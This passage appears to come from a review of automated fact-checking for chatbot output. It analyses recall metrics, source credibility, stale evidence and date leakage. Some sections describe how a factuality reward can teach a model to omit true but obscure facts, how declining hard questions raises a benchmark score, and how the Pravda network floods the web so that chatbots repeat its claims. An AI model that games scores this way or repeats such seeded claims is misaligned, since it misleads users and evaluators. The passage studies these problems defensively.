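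A model could be as truthful in Danish as in English but score lower in Danish because the checker could confirm fewer of its true claims. Translating the Danish claims and checking them against English Wikipedia might help with internationally known subjects, but it would probably do little for Varnholt, whose medal is more likely to appear in a Danish reference work.

Average accuracy across many subjects can hide gaps in the sources, because models write much more about some subjects than others. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-5.1's collection of facts has about 86,000 entries for the United States and only about 1,000 for China. The collection's overall accuracy figure therefore depends very little on how well the sources cover China.

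### Lists of facts taken from retrieved pages

Recall measures whether an answer includes what it should. Jafari and colleagues, who objected to basing recall on a typical number of claims, instead list the facts the answer should contain. They retrieve pages about the question and have a language model extract facts from them and rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and for salience (how central it is to the topic). They rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combine them into a weight. The weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the answer includes, divided by the total weight of all the listed facts.

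A fact that the retrieved pages don't mention can't appear on the list, however important it is. The encyclopedia article on Varnholt yields four facts, one of which is the wrong year, 1948. With equal weights, the chatbot's biography has a recall of 75% because it gives the correct year, 1938. If it had repeated the encyclopedia's mistake, its recall would be 100%. Its true claim about the medal doesn't count toward recall, and it lowers the biography's precision.

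The instructions for judging recall tell the language model to assume every fact on the list is true, so nothing at that stage would catch the wrong year. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing, noisy or conflicting evidence can distort the results.

Their biography results suggest that the retrieved evidence was thin. They used biographies of the same 183 people as Min and colleagues, with Wikipedia as the main source, but found support for only 13.3% of the claims by GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model. Human annotators had found support for 58.3% of ChatGPT's claims in 2023. The newer model is unlikely to have been so much less accurate. The average list of facts for a biography had only about 11 entries, so the program probably retrieved or extracted far less than the annotators read. The recall scores, which ranged from 3.0% to 10.9%, rely on the same evidence and are just as hard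 to interpret.

### What a reward teaches a model to leave out

A training reward based on a checker's score favours well-documented claims over equally true obscure ones, and it can even penalise the obscure ones. The first part of the reward that Chen and colleagues used is S/(T + 1), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Suppose the model is considering one more claim, and the checker has a probability p of finding support for it. On average, the new value is (S + p)/(T + 2), which is higher than the old one only if

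p > S/(T + 1).

With 17 supported claims out of 20, the threshold is 17/21, or 0.81. Adding a true claim about a famous person, which the checker would confirm 95% of the time, raises the expected reward, while adding a true claim about an obscure person, with a 70% chance of confirmation, lowers it, even if the model's confidence in the claim is 100%. The reward's bonus for each additional supported claim lowers the threshold, so the loss may be small or disappear in practice.

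Some WildHallucinations results show a related incentive to refuse difficult questions. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the highest average score, 93.4%, but answered only 72.6% of the questions. GPT-4o scored 92.3% and answered 95.5%. On the 5,891 subjects that all five leading models answered, GPT-4o scored 95.1% and Haiku 93.7%. Haiku therefore led the overall ranking because it declined harder questions, which the average score does not penalize. FActScore does not penalize this either, and Min and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model declines to answer alongside its score.

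These results show which kinds of responses score well, but not how training on the score would change a model, since Anthropic presumably didn't train Haiku on this benchmark. To test that directly, researchers could independently verify a set of obscure facts, count how many a model mentions before and after training with a factuality reward, and compare the change with that for well-documented facts. If the model stopped mentioning the obscure facts but could still state them when asked directly, training would have taught it to omit them.

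Developers could stop penalising obscure truths by subtracting points only for refuted claims and ignoring insufficient ones. But then the model could invent details about obscure subjects with little risk of a penalty. At six links from Bush, for example, this reward would penalise only 1% of GPT-5 mini's claims. Whether that would be better than penalising all 44% depends on how many of the insufficient claims are true.

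## Studies of source quality in web search

If Wikipedia doesn't mention Ilse Varnholt's medal, a checker can search the open web, where it might find a botanical society's list of winners or an unreliable site that repeats a rumour. To learn how often search leads to unreliable sites, researchers have recorded which sources chatbots cite. They have also given the same language model better and worse evidence to see how much its verdicts change.

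### What chatbots cite

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) examined the sources that four chatbots cite when they search the web: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Perplexity, and Alibaba's Qwen Chat. The study used 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters in various countries. One claim was that coughing loudly may help during a heart attack. A program entered each claim on the chatbots' websites in six wordings, producing 600 answers per chatbot.

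To rate the cited sites, the researchers mainly used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates about 8,000 domains. They counted a site as credible if its rating was "mostly factual" or higher, as not credible if its rating was "low", "very low" or "satire", and as neither if its rating was "mixed". They also added their own rules, such as treating government and research sites as credible and social media as mixed. They left unrated sites out of the percentages.

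| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources cited per answer | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Credible share of rated sources | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Non-credible share of rated sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Answers citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Answers citing a fact-checking site | 89% | 90% | 80% | 63% |

Very few of the rated sources are in the worst categories, but between 13% (Perplexity) and 27% (GPT-5) are mixed. Social media makes up less than 5% of each chatbot's citations, so most of the mixed sources are probably other sites with uneven records.

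A longer list of sources is also more likely to include a bad one. The share of sources that are non-credible is about three times as high for GPT-5 as for Perplexity, but GPT-5's answers are more than four times as likely to cite a disinformation site.

An automated fact-checker would probably find worse sources than these for many of the claims it has to check. Vykopal and colleagues used only claims that a fact-checking organisation had already investigated, and most of the answers cited at least one fact-checking site. Other claims, such as the one about Varnholt's medal, have no published fact-check. Leaving out unrated sites probably also makes the results look better, because the only pages about an obscure subject may be on small sites that nobody has rated. Three of the four chatbots had their lowest share of credible sources on local claims.

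Web searches also often lead back to Wikipedia. It was the most cited site for GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the second most cited for the other two. GPT-5 cited it 641 times, more than twice as often as any other site. A checker that searches the web to check a Wikipedia article against another source may get the same article again.

Vykopal and colleagues then split the answers into claims and had a language model compare each one with the pages the chatbot had cited. The pages supported between 74% and 86% of the claims, depending on the chatbot. Qwen Chat rarely cited a non-credible site, but when it did, such sites supported about 60% of the claims in the answer. A checker that treats every page as equally credible would mark those claims as supported.

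Still, the credibility percentages don't distinguish between relying on a source for facts and citing it only to report its position, as a chatbot might do with the Russian foreign ministry.

### Asking as a believer or a fact-checker

Three of the six wordings were meant to sound like a fact-checker, for example "Is it true that...", and three like someone who already believed the claim, for example "Certain discoveries have shown that...". The believer's wordings raised GPT-4o's non-credible share from 1.8% to 2.7% and lowered GPT-5's credible share from 72.8% to 69.9%. Perplexity's credible share stayed at 86.3%.

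These differences are small, and the confidence intervals overlap. Vykopal and colleagues describe the effect on the credible share as statistically significant. But both figures they give for this comparison also appear elsewhere in the same table, as differences between pairs of chatbots, so the figures may have been copied into the wrong row.

The test may also understate the effect of phrasing, because the two sets of wordings overlap. One of the fact-checker's wordings starts with "Given that" and asks for an explanation with evidence, which assumes that the claim is true, and one of the believer's is an ordinary question. Comparing only the clearest examples might have shown a larger difference. This matters for checkers such as VeriScore, which enter the claim into Google as written and so search much as a believer would.

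The difference was larger in the 58 of GPT-5's 600 answers that followed longer reasoning. The credible share was 85.8% in those answers and 69.8% in the rest. Longer reasoning may have helped GPT-5 select better sources. However, the model itself determined when to reason for longer, so it may have done so more often for claims with better sources.

### The Pravda network

On the war in Ukraine, the four chatbots cited 129 disinformation sources, and about three quarters of them had links to Russian propaganda outlets. One such outlet was News Pravda, part of the Pravda network of about 150 websites. These sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce no original content, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found 207 false claims on the network, according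 to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, had warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. It used the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic of publishing many copies of a claim so that language models learn it in training or find it when they search.

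Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that the chatbots' mistakes have a different cause. A data void is a topic on which a search finds few reliable pages, so that unreliable ones rank highly by default. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, asking each question four times per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) endorsed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The citations depended heavily on the type of question:

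| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's report | Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on narrow claims from Pravda stories | Are US laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Three on widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |

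Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim. Most of the others either warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also say it used obscure questions and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Obscure questions can't explain most of the gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 false answers came from the ten narrower questions, the rate for those questions would be only 6.6%. The way NewsGuard classified answers or its choice of chatbots could explain more.

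The timing may also have mattered, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April, several weeks after NewsGuard published its report. By then, a chatbot that searched for one of NewsGuard's five questions could have found the report or news coverage of it. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to the study, shows that NewsGuard's question about whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, produced no Pravda citations. Fact-checkers have debunked the claim that he had, which is also on Vykopal and colleagues' list.

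Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce Pravda citations for all types of questions, so they take the pattern in the table as evidence for data voids. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a campaign to flood the web would also succeed first on topics with few competing pages. They acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps but doubt that Pravda does, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the topic.

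Other writers treat the two explanations as compatible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may groom chatbots by targeting data voids. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes some failures to false stories that have spread widely enough to reach search results, and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots.

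Citations also don't reliably show where false answers come from. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that endorsed a false claim but never cited Pravda. It may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out invention but consider it unlikely because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions.

The publisher's motive doesn't affect an automated fact-checker's verdict, because a page that confirms a false claim raises e in the score formula whether someone planted the page or it merely had no competition. Alyukov and colleagues are somewhat reassured that ordinary users rarely ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics, but a fact-checking program generates such questions all the time because it splits every text into narrow claims. Copilot accounts for 28 of the 34 Pravda citations, and it cited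 the network in 35% of its answers to the ten narrower questions. Requiring two supporting pages wouldn't help much, because the network's sites republish the same material.

The motive affects the choice of remedy. If the problem is one network, search companies can block its sites. If the problem is a lack of reliable pages, another unreliable site could take the network's place. Alyukov and colleagues therefore recommend warnings on searches with few good results and more support for journalism and research on neglected topics.

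### Changing the evidence but not the model

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) measured how much bad evidence affects a verdict, which lists of cited sites don't show. They gave the same models different evidence for the same claims. They used four sets of claims, including AVeriTeC's real-world claims and ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts. Their "gold" evidence is what human annotators had already linked to each claim.

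Two of Meta's Llama models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with gold evidence than with retrieved evidence, depending on the model and dataset. Compared with seeing the claim alone, retrieved evidence raised the larger model's accuracy by 6.8 points on AVeriTeC but lowered it by 19.4 points on ClimateCheck. ClimateCheck's posts and abstracts share few words, so keyword search often returns the wrong abstracts.

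A smaller test with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, had similar results:

| Evidence given to Claude | Correct on AVeriTeC (63 claims) | Correct on ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved in one search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Retrieved, with a second search on request | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, Claude gave 27 fewer correct verdicts with the results of one search than with no evidence. The drop may have come from irrelevant passages rather than misleading ones. A careful checker should answer "insufficient" when the search returns irrelevant pages, but the benchmark counts that verdict as wrong if its annotators had found better evidence. Counting how many of the previously correct verdicts changed to "insufficient" would show whether the evidence misled Claude or just failed to help.

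The search used a basic method that ranked documents by the words they shared with the claim. Its top five results contained only about an eighth of the relevant evidence for AVeriTeC. A commercial search engine would probably do better. In the ClaimCheck comparison described earlier, saved web pages made GPT-4o more accurate on AVeriTeC.

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, but their results support this less clearly for ClimateCheck. Adding the reported gains from gold evidence to the accuracy with retrieved evidence gives about 42% for the smaller Llama and 50% for the larger one. Both did better without any evidence, at 53% and 54%. The sums are approximate because the two sets of results came from slightly different search methods, but they suggest that the models had trouble applying a scientific abstract to an informal post even when given the right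 one.

Gold evidence also helped Claude surprisingly little, adding only four correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck compared with no evidence. Claude had probably learned about many of these claims in training. Some labels are also easy to guess from the wording. A simple statistical classifier given only the text of the claims got 60% of ClimateCheck right, compared with 35% for random guessing. Claims about little-known subjects would better test what evidence adds.

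All the evidence in these experiments came from fixed collections supplied with the benchmarks. The results therefore show what happens when a search returns irrelevant pages, but they don't measure the effect of relevant pages from publishers who get their facts wrong.

### When the evidence contains the verdict

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, compared open web search with a curated database. This was the test mentioned earlier, in which 15 models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given each claim. The database contained GPT-3.5 summaries of more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles. For each of 6,137 claims, a program found the most similar summaries and gave them to the model.

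The models were scored by macro F1, which averages the F1 score over the six ratings so that rare ratings count as much as common ones. GPT-4o scored 0.27 from memory, about 0.77 with web search, and 0.90 with the summaries instead of web search. The summaries improved the models' scores by 233% on average.

Each summary ends with PolitiFact's verdict, so these results are weaker support for curated sources than they appear. The database included the article about every test claim, and the program placed the right summary among the top six 98% of the time. A model could therefore do well by finding the matching summary and copying its rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' key limitation is access to the right information rather than how they reason about it. The experiment can't establish this, because the models didn't have to work out a rating from the evidence.

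The search version of GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, so part of its improvement probably came from finding the published verdict. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it, but they seem to have hardly used it. Without the summaries, the two Gemini models tested with search gave a web address in only 14 of more than 12,000 answers. The abstract calls the gains from search "moderate", but that description combines a large improvement for OpenAI's models with results from a Gemini search feature that barely worked.

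A fairer test would remove the verdicts from the summaries and leave out the article about the claim itself. The model would then have to reason from related fact-checks, as it must when a claim is new.

Looking up old fact-checking verdicts is still useful because politicians and social media users often repeat claims that someone has already checked. It would help little in checking a chatbot's biography of a botanist, since probably no one has checked most of those claims before.

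### When sources disagree

A web search can return one page that supports a claim and another that contradicts it. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had retired from international football over remarks by the French president. Google returned a BBC article and a conflicting one from Mehr, an Iranian news agency that Media Bias/Fact Check considers untrustworthy.

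To find more cases of conflicting search results, Ge and colleagues turned 3,180 claims from existing collections into yes-or-no questions and saved Google's top ten results for each. GPT-4 classified 611 of the questions (19%) as having results that supported both answers, and people confirmed a conflict for 287 (9% of all the questions). Fact-checkers choose claims that people dispute, so the share with conflicting results would probably be lower for the dates and job titles in a typical biography.

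Counting pages is a poor way to settle a conflict if some are much more reliable than others. Suppose that one site, which is right 95% of the time, reports that Varnholt won her medal. Three other sites, each right 60% of the time, say that she didn't. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand and the sites make their mistakes independently, the odds that she won are

(0.95/0.05) ÷ (0.60/0.40)³ = 19 ÷ 3.4, or about 5.6 to 1.

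A majority vote would reject the claim. A checker that assumed all four sites were right 80% of the time would put the odds at 16 to 1 against it. Source credibility can therefore reverse a verdict if the checker estimates it well.

Ge and colleagues tested three ways of giving a checker this information, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The checker could discard pages from low-credibility sites, rank pages partly by credibility, or show the language model a description of each publisher alongside the text. Discarding pages changed accuracy by 0.2 points or less on the 611 questions, and ranking by credibility lowered it by 2.5 to 4.1 points. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible site often doesn't have the most relevant page.

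Showing the descriptions to the model worked better. The table gives the change in accuracy on the 611 questions when the model saw the descriptions, compared with the same or a very similar prompt without them:

| Instructions to the model | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | +1.8 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Reason before answering | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Disregard unreliable text | +2.3 | +1.1 | −2.5 |

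The average gain from publisher descriptions is less than one percentage point. Ge and colleagues report larger improvements, including 10 points in F1 for Llama and 5 points in accuracy for Mistral, but their comparisons don't seem to keep the instructions the same. Asking Llama to reason before answering raised its accuracy by 6.2 points without any information about publishers, so if a comparison adds both reasoning and descriptions, an improvement from the reasoning can be mistaken for an effect of the descriptions.

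Accuracy is also a weak measure here because "no" was the correct answer to 486 of the 611 questions. A program that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time, more often than most of the methods tested.

Ge and colleagues also had four language-technology researchers each judge ten claims with conflicting evidence. The researchers often answered "unsure", and their accuracy was 49.5% without information about the publishers and 50.3% with the ratings. The test used only 20 claims, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the ratings.

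### Background checks on publishers

Media Bias/Fact Check doesn't cover every site a search might return. In 2024, Michael Schlichtkrull, the first author of AVeriTeC, proposed that a language model write a background check on each publisher. According to Ge and colleagues, he tried this on only 20 claims. Ge and colleagues ran a larger test, in which a program searched Google for the publisher's history, its existing credibility ratings and any record of misinformation. A language model then summarised the results for the checker.

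A written assessment of a source can give reasons that a single score can't. It might explain that a site is reliable on local news but belongs to a political party, so the fact-checker could treat its election coverage with more caution. Ge and colleagues found some support for this idea, since converting the descriptions into scores for ranking worked worse than showing them to the model in full.

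But the automatic checks added no consistent benefit over the existing ratings. Using the checks for sites without a rating raised Llama's accuracy from 73.2% to 75.0% when it answered directly, but lowered it from 78.1% to 75.3% when it reasoned first. All three models did worse when pages were discarded based on the automatic checks than when they were discarded based on the ratings alone. In the small test with people, accuracy fell to 48.5% when participants also received the automatic checks.

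A background check based on a web search is limited by what the search finds, as is the fact-check it is supposed to improve. The search may find little about a small publisher, or mainly what the publisher says about itself. If it finds an existing rating of the publisher, the check largely repeats that rating and shouldn't count as a second opinion.

### What the ratings are based on

Ratings written by people also need a standard of accuracy, and different standards can produce very different results. Vykopal and colleagues rated 75% of GPT-4o's sources as credible. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, the figure was nearly 99% for the OpenAI models that DeVerna and colleagues studied, including a search version of GPT-4o. The two studies used different claims, but they also rated sources differently. DeVerna and colleagues used NewsGuard's scores for news sites and left out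 any site without a score. Vykopal and colleagues included social media and counted it as mixed.

Rating a source's credibility requires some judgment. Vykopal and colleagues normally treated government websites as credible, but they listed the Russian foreign ministry's site as non-credible. That seems sensible for claims about the war in Ukraine, though it shows that their rule for government sites wasn't enough by itself. They also acknowledge that ratings can reflect regional or cultural biases.

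DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's models tended to cite left-leaning sites, even with PolitiFact excluded. They measured a site's leaning by who had shared its links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. This describes a site's audience, not its accuracy, so the result could mean either that the search was biased or that the most accurate sites on these claims had left-leaning audiences. Balancing the citations politically would improve the evidence only if the search was biased.

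A publisher's rating is also weak evidence about an individual page. Ge and colleagues report that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources in their collection as unreliable. The people who labelled the evidence had considered most of those flagged sources trustworthy, so the ratings did identify problems that people had missed. But a checker that relied on the ratings would still have accepted most of the misleading sources. Similarly, you can't tell from a rating for Wikipedia as a whole that the article on Varnholt has the wrong year.

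Researchers could test the ratings by measuring c and e for each group of publishers against independently verified facts. A checker could then use the results to weigh conflicting pages, as in the medal example. Each subject would need its own measurements, because a site that reports football scores correctly may be unreliable about a war.

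## Studies of outdated evidence

Even a careful publisher's page can become stale, meaning that it was correct when written but the facts have since changed. Besides relying on stale pages, a checker can make the opposite mistake and judge a claim by pages that appeared after the claim was made.

### Four dates

A verdict can depend on four dates: when someone made the claim, the time the claim is about, when someone wrote the evidence, and when the checker runs. For example, the claim "SpaceX is a privately held company" was true until the company sold shares to the public. The shares began trading on 12 June 2026, according to KIOS's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). A checker that uses a copy of Wikipedia from 1 May 2026 could therefore reach a different verdict from one that searches the live web in July.

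| Claim | Correct answer | Verdict from the May copy | Verdict from live search in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SpaceX is a privately held company", written on 10 May | True when written | Supported | Refuted |
| The same sentence, written on 1 July | False | Supported | Refuted |
| "SpaceX was privately held in 2025", written on 1 July | True | Supported | Depends on whether the checker notices the listing date |

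The May copy fails on the July sentence because the evidence predates the period the claim describes. Live search fails on the May sentence because the checker treats "is" as referring to the day of the check. A checker could avoid this second mistake by adding the date of writing to each claim when it replaces pronouns with names to make the claim self-contained.

Some facts change too fast for a saved copy to stay current. Avcioglu (2026), in *SpaceX shares jump over 11% in Nasdaq debut after record $75B IPO*, put the share price at around $168 shortly before noon on the first day, while KIOS gave a closing price of $160.95. These can both be right because they are prices at different times. The two reports also disagree about a fact that doesn't change, the year SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company xAI. Avcioglu gives 2025 and KIOS gives 2026, so at least one report was wrong the day it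 appeared.

### Wikipedia before and after an edit

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, tested whether a checker changes its verdict when its evidence changes. They collected about 200 million revisions of Wikipedia articles and used a classifier to pick out some 305,000 edited sentences. Annotators found that 107,056 of these edits (35%) had changed a fact. For each one, they tried to write one claim that only the old sentence supports and another that only the new sentence supports. For example, an editor updated the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. The old sentence refutes the claim that there were more than 400 cases, and the new sentence supports it.

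The resulting dataset, VitaminC, has 325,724 pairs of a claim and a sentence from these edits. Another 163,180 pairs are based on claims from FEVER and use evidence that annotators altered by hand. A small language model trained only on FEVER correctly judged 55% of the pairs from real edits. When altered evidence should have reversed its verdict on a FEVER claim, it changed its answer only 56% of the time. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised both figures to 86%.

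Those models are tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the data. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that about 47% of VitaminC's real edits alter a number. It selects 5,227 test-set cases in which a claim's correct verdict changes only because a number in the evidence changed.

Some of the edits in VitaminC aren't updates, though. One changed the ancestry of the boxer Diego Corrales's parents, which can't have changed since his birth. Another raised total sales of Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million "through September 2014" to 5.264 million "through July 2014". A running total can't be higher two months earlier, so at least one of those sentences is wrong. VitaminC treats all these edits alike because it only tests whether the verdict follows from the sentence provided, and the model never has to choose between an old sentence and a new one.

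### Old and new passages together

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested that choice with questions instead of claims. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find sentences in which a fact had changed. Language models then turned each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one, producing 96,124 questions. The researchers tested three models on 10,000 of them. They gave the models the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and instructed them to prioritise the newest information.

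In the results below, each model received seven passages, one of which contained the current answer. In the remaining answers, which are not shown, the model expressed uncertainty.

| Other six passages | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All irrelevant | 92.6% right, 4.6% wrong | 86.9% right, 6.0% wrong | 74.9% right, 4.6% wrong |
| One outdated, five irrelevant | 79.8% right, 15.9% wrong | 70.0% right, 20.8% wrong | 54.3% right, 20.9% wrong |

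Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one more than tripled the share of wrong answers for every model. Irrelevant passages did little harm by comparison.

The models' answers depended on the order of the passages as well as their dates. The table shows results with the most relevant passages first. The larger Llama answered 86.2% of the questions correctly with the newest passages first and 73.2% with the oldest first. Qwen did much better with the oldest first, at 60.4% compared with 37.9% with the newest first. Developers therefore can't fix this problem with one ordering for every model.

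Keeping outdated passages out of the results would be safer, but it is difficult. Ouyang and colleagues built a search engine containing both old and current versions of the articles. Its top five results included a current version for 87% of the questions and an outdated one for 88%. When they made it favour recent documents, the share of questions with an outdated version fell to 50%, but the share with a current version also fell, to 70%. A similar preference on the live web could hide good evidence about obscure subjects. For example, it could push down the article on Ilse Varnholt if nobody had edited it for years, even though her nationality hasn't changed in that time.

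A fact-checker starts with a claim that already contains either the old or the new answer. An outdated passage would support the old answer and contradict the new one, so it would lower c and raise e in the score formula. The effect could differ in size from the one in HoH, partly because HoH's outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles. Outdated pages on the real web are more varied, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. The models in HoH also date from 2024, and the largest of the three performed best, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

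### How sources change and disappear

HoH also gives a rough idea of how fast a copy of Wikipedia goes out of date. Semnani and colleagues' estimates imply that English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion facts, so 96,124 changes in five months is about one fact in 25,000. The real number of changes is higher because the researchers filtered out many edits, but most of an encyclopedia still seems to go out of date slowly. The changes are presumably concentrated on people and companies in the news, which chatbot users are also likely to ask about.

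Edit counts don't show how long editors took to record an event, or which events they missed. The delay can also differ between languages. Conia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, found a person in Wikidata whose English description included a date of death while the Russian one gave only a date of birth. A checker that relied on the Russian description couldn't confirm that this person had died.

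That is one example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Conia and colleagues also had people check the names of popular Wikidata entries in ten languages, and the checkers judged about 20% of them incorrect. But that figure includes simple mistakes such as "Oliver Giroud" for the footballer Olivier Giroud. To measure the delay, researchers could take events with known dates, such as deaths and stock market listings, and record when each language edition first mentioned them.

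Pages can also vanish, a problem known as link rot. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues built AVeriTeC from 8,000 fact-checking articles, they discarded 802 that were dead or behind a paywall. They don't report how many were dead, so the figure doesn't measure link rot. To protect their own evidence, they saved a copy of each page they used in the Internet Archive.

A missing page causes a different error from a stale one. If the only website listing winners of the Lindqvist Medal goes offline, the verdict on the claim about Varnholt's medal changes from "supported" to "insufficient", even though the claim is still true. Missing pages lower c, but they don't make false claims more likely to pass.

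### Evidence from after the claim

In April 2020, Facebook was removing posts claiming that COVID-19 had been made in a laboratory. In May 2021 it began to allow them, because the idea that the virus came from a laboratory was attracting serious attention. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) uses this case to distinguish a change in the evidence from a change in the facts. The origin of the virus was the same on both dates, whereas the facts about SpaceX changed when it stopped being private. Someone checking the 2020 claim today should use everything published since. But a test of how well a program handles new claims becomes too easy if the program can read what people learned later.

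Outdated evidence matters most for false claims. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that evidence against a rumour often doesn't exist until a fact-checker publishes it. Their example is the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before the rumour spread, nobody had reason to write that vaccine production would spare sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance obtained from sharks.

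Glockner and colleagues examined how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 claims. They set aside 25 that a text-based program couldn't handle, such as claims about manipulated images. Fact-checkers had found evidence directly contradicting only 20 of the other 75 (27%). For 49 (65%), they needed to know where the claim came from, for instance a satirical article or a misreading of a tax law. A program that searches only for the content of a claim would struggle to refute those 49.

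Search results can hide this difficulty by including the finished fact-check. Glockner and colleagues studied MultiFC, a collection of fact-checked claims with saved Google results. An automatic search for telltale phrases and web addresses flagged about 70% of its 16,244 false or misleading claims as having a result that came from a fact-check or revealed the verdict. The researchers then checked samples of these claims by hand, confirming such a leak for 97 of 100 flagged claims and finding one for 32 of 100 unflagged claims. Together these figures suggest that about 77% of the claims had leaked evidence.

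A small language model trained on PolitiFact's claims in MultiFC correctly rated 59% of the claims with leaked evidence and 26% of the claims without it. The two groups contained different claims, but a further test on the same claims with and without leaked evidence confirmed that the leaks raised accuracy.

Later evidence can also make a correct label look wrong. In the second sample, Glockner and colleagues found evidence supporting 40 of the 100 claims. For 35, the evidence was misinformation, but the other five claims had become true after someone made them.

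Glockner and colleagues' figures apply to rumours that professional fact-checkers thought worth investigating. Missing counter-evidence is less of a problem for chatbot biographies, because their errors are often wrong dates or jobs that an ordinary web page can contradict.

### Do date limits work?

Schlichtkrull and colleagues say that AVeriTeC only approximately excludes evidence published after a claim. When annotators couldn't find the claim's date, they used the date of the fact-checking article, which may have appeared several days later. Google's publication dates for web pages are also sometimes wrong.

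Lu and Setiawan tried to measure how much later evidence AVeriTeC had failed to exclude. They looked for publication dates in the web addresses and code of its evidence pages, and found reliable ones for 2,232 of 5,565 answers. Of those, 419 (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim. The rate might differ for the other answers, since pages without a clear date include many social media posts and paywalled articles.

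They then asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized language model, to judge 2,513 claims. It was right 84.4% of the time with the full set of evidence and 78.2% with only the evidence they could date to before the claim. The date filter also removed every page with no usable date, including some that probably existed when the claim was made. The abstract therefore goes too far in describing the difference, 6.3 points before rounding, as inflation from later evidence.

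For 1,361 of the claims, the filter left no evidence, and using the full set raised accuracy by 9.0 points. For the other 1,152, it raised accuracy by 3.1 points, which Lu and Setiawan treat as the most that hindsight could explain. But that limit applies only to those claims; hindsight may also explain part of the 9.0-point gain, and the test can't measure how much. On QuanTemp++, another benchmark, only 4.1% of the evidence was later than the claim, and removing it made almost no difference.

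A date filter on a live search engine isn't reliable either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that publishers update pages without changing the stated date, and that old articles can carry new comments or sidebars. A 2015 profile of SpaceX with a paragraph added in June 2026 could pass a filter for pages published before May 2026. The search engine also ranks old pages with its current algorithm, which may favour pages that only later turned out to be important. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that such leaks substantially inflated the measured accuracy of language models asked to "predict" events that had already happened. Fact-checking benchmarks that use the same filters could have the same problem, although the paper's experiments didn't involve fact-checking.

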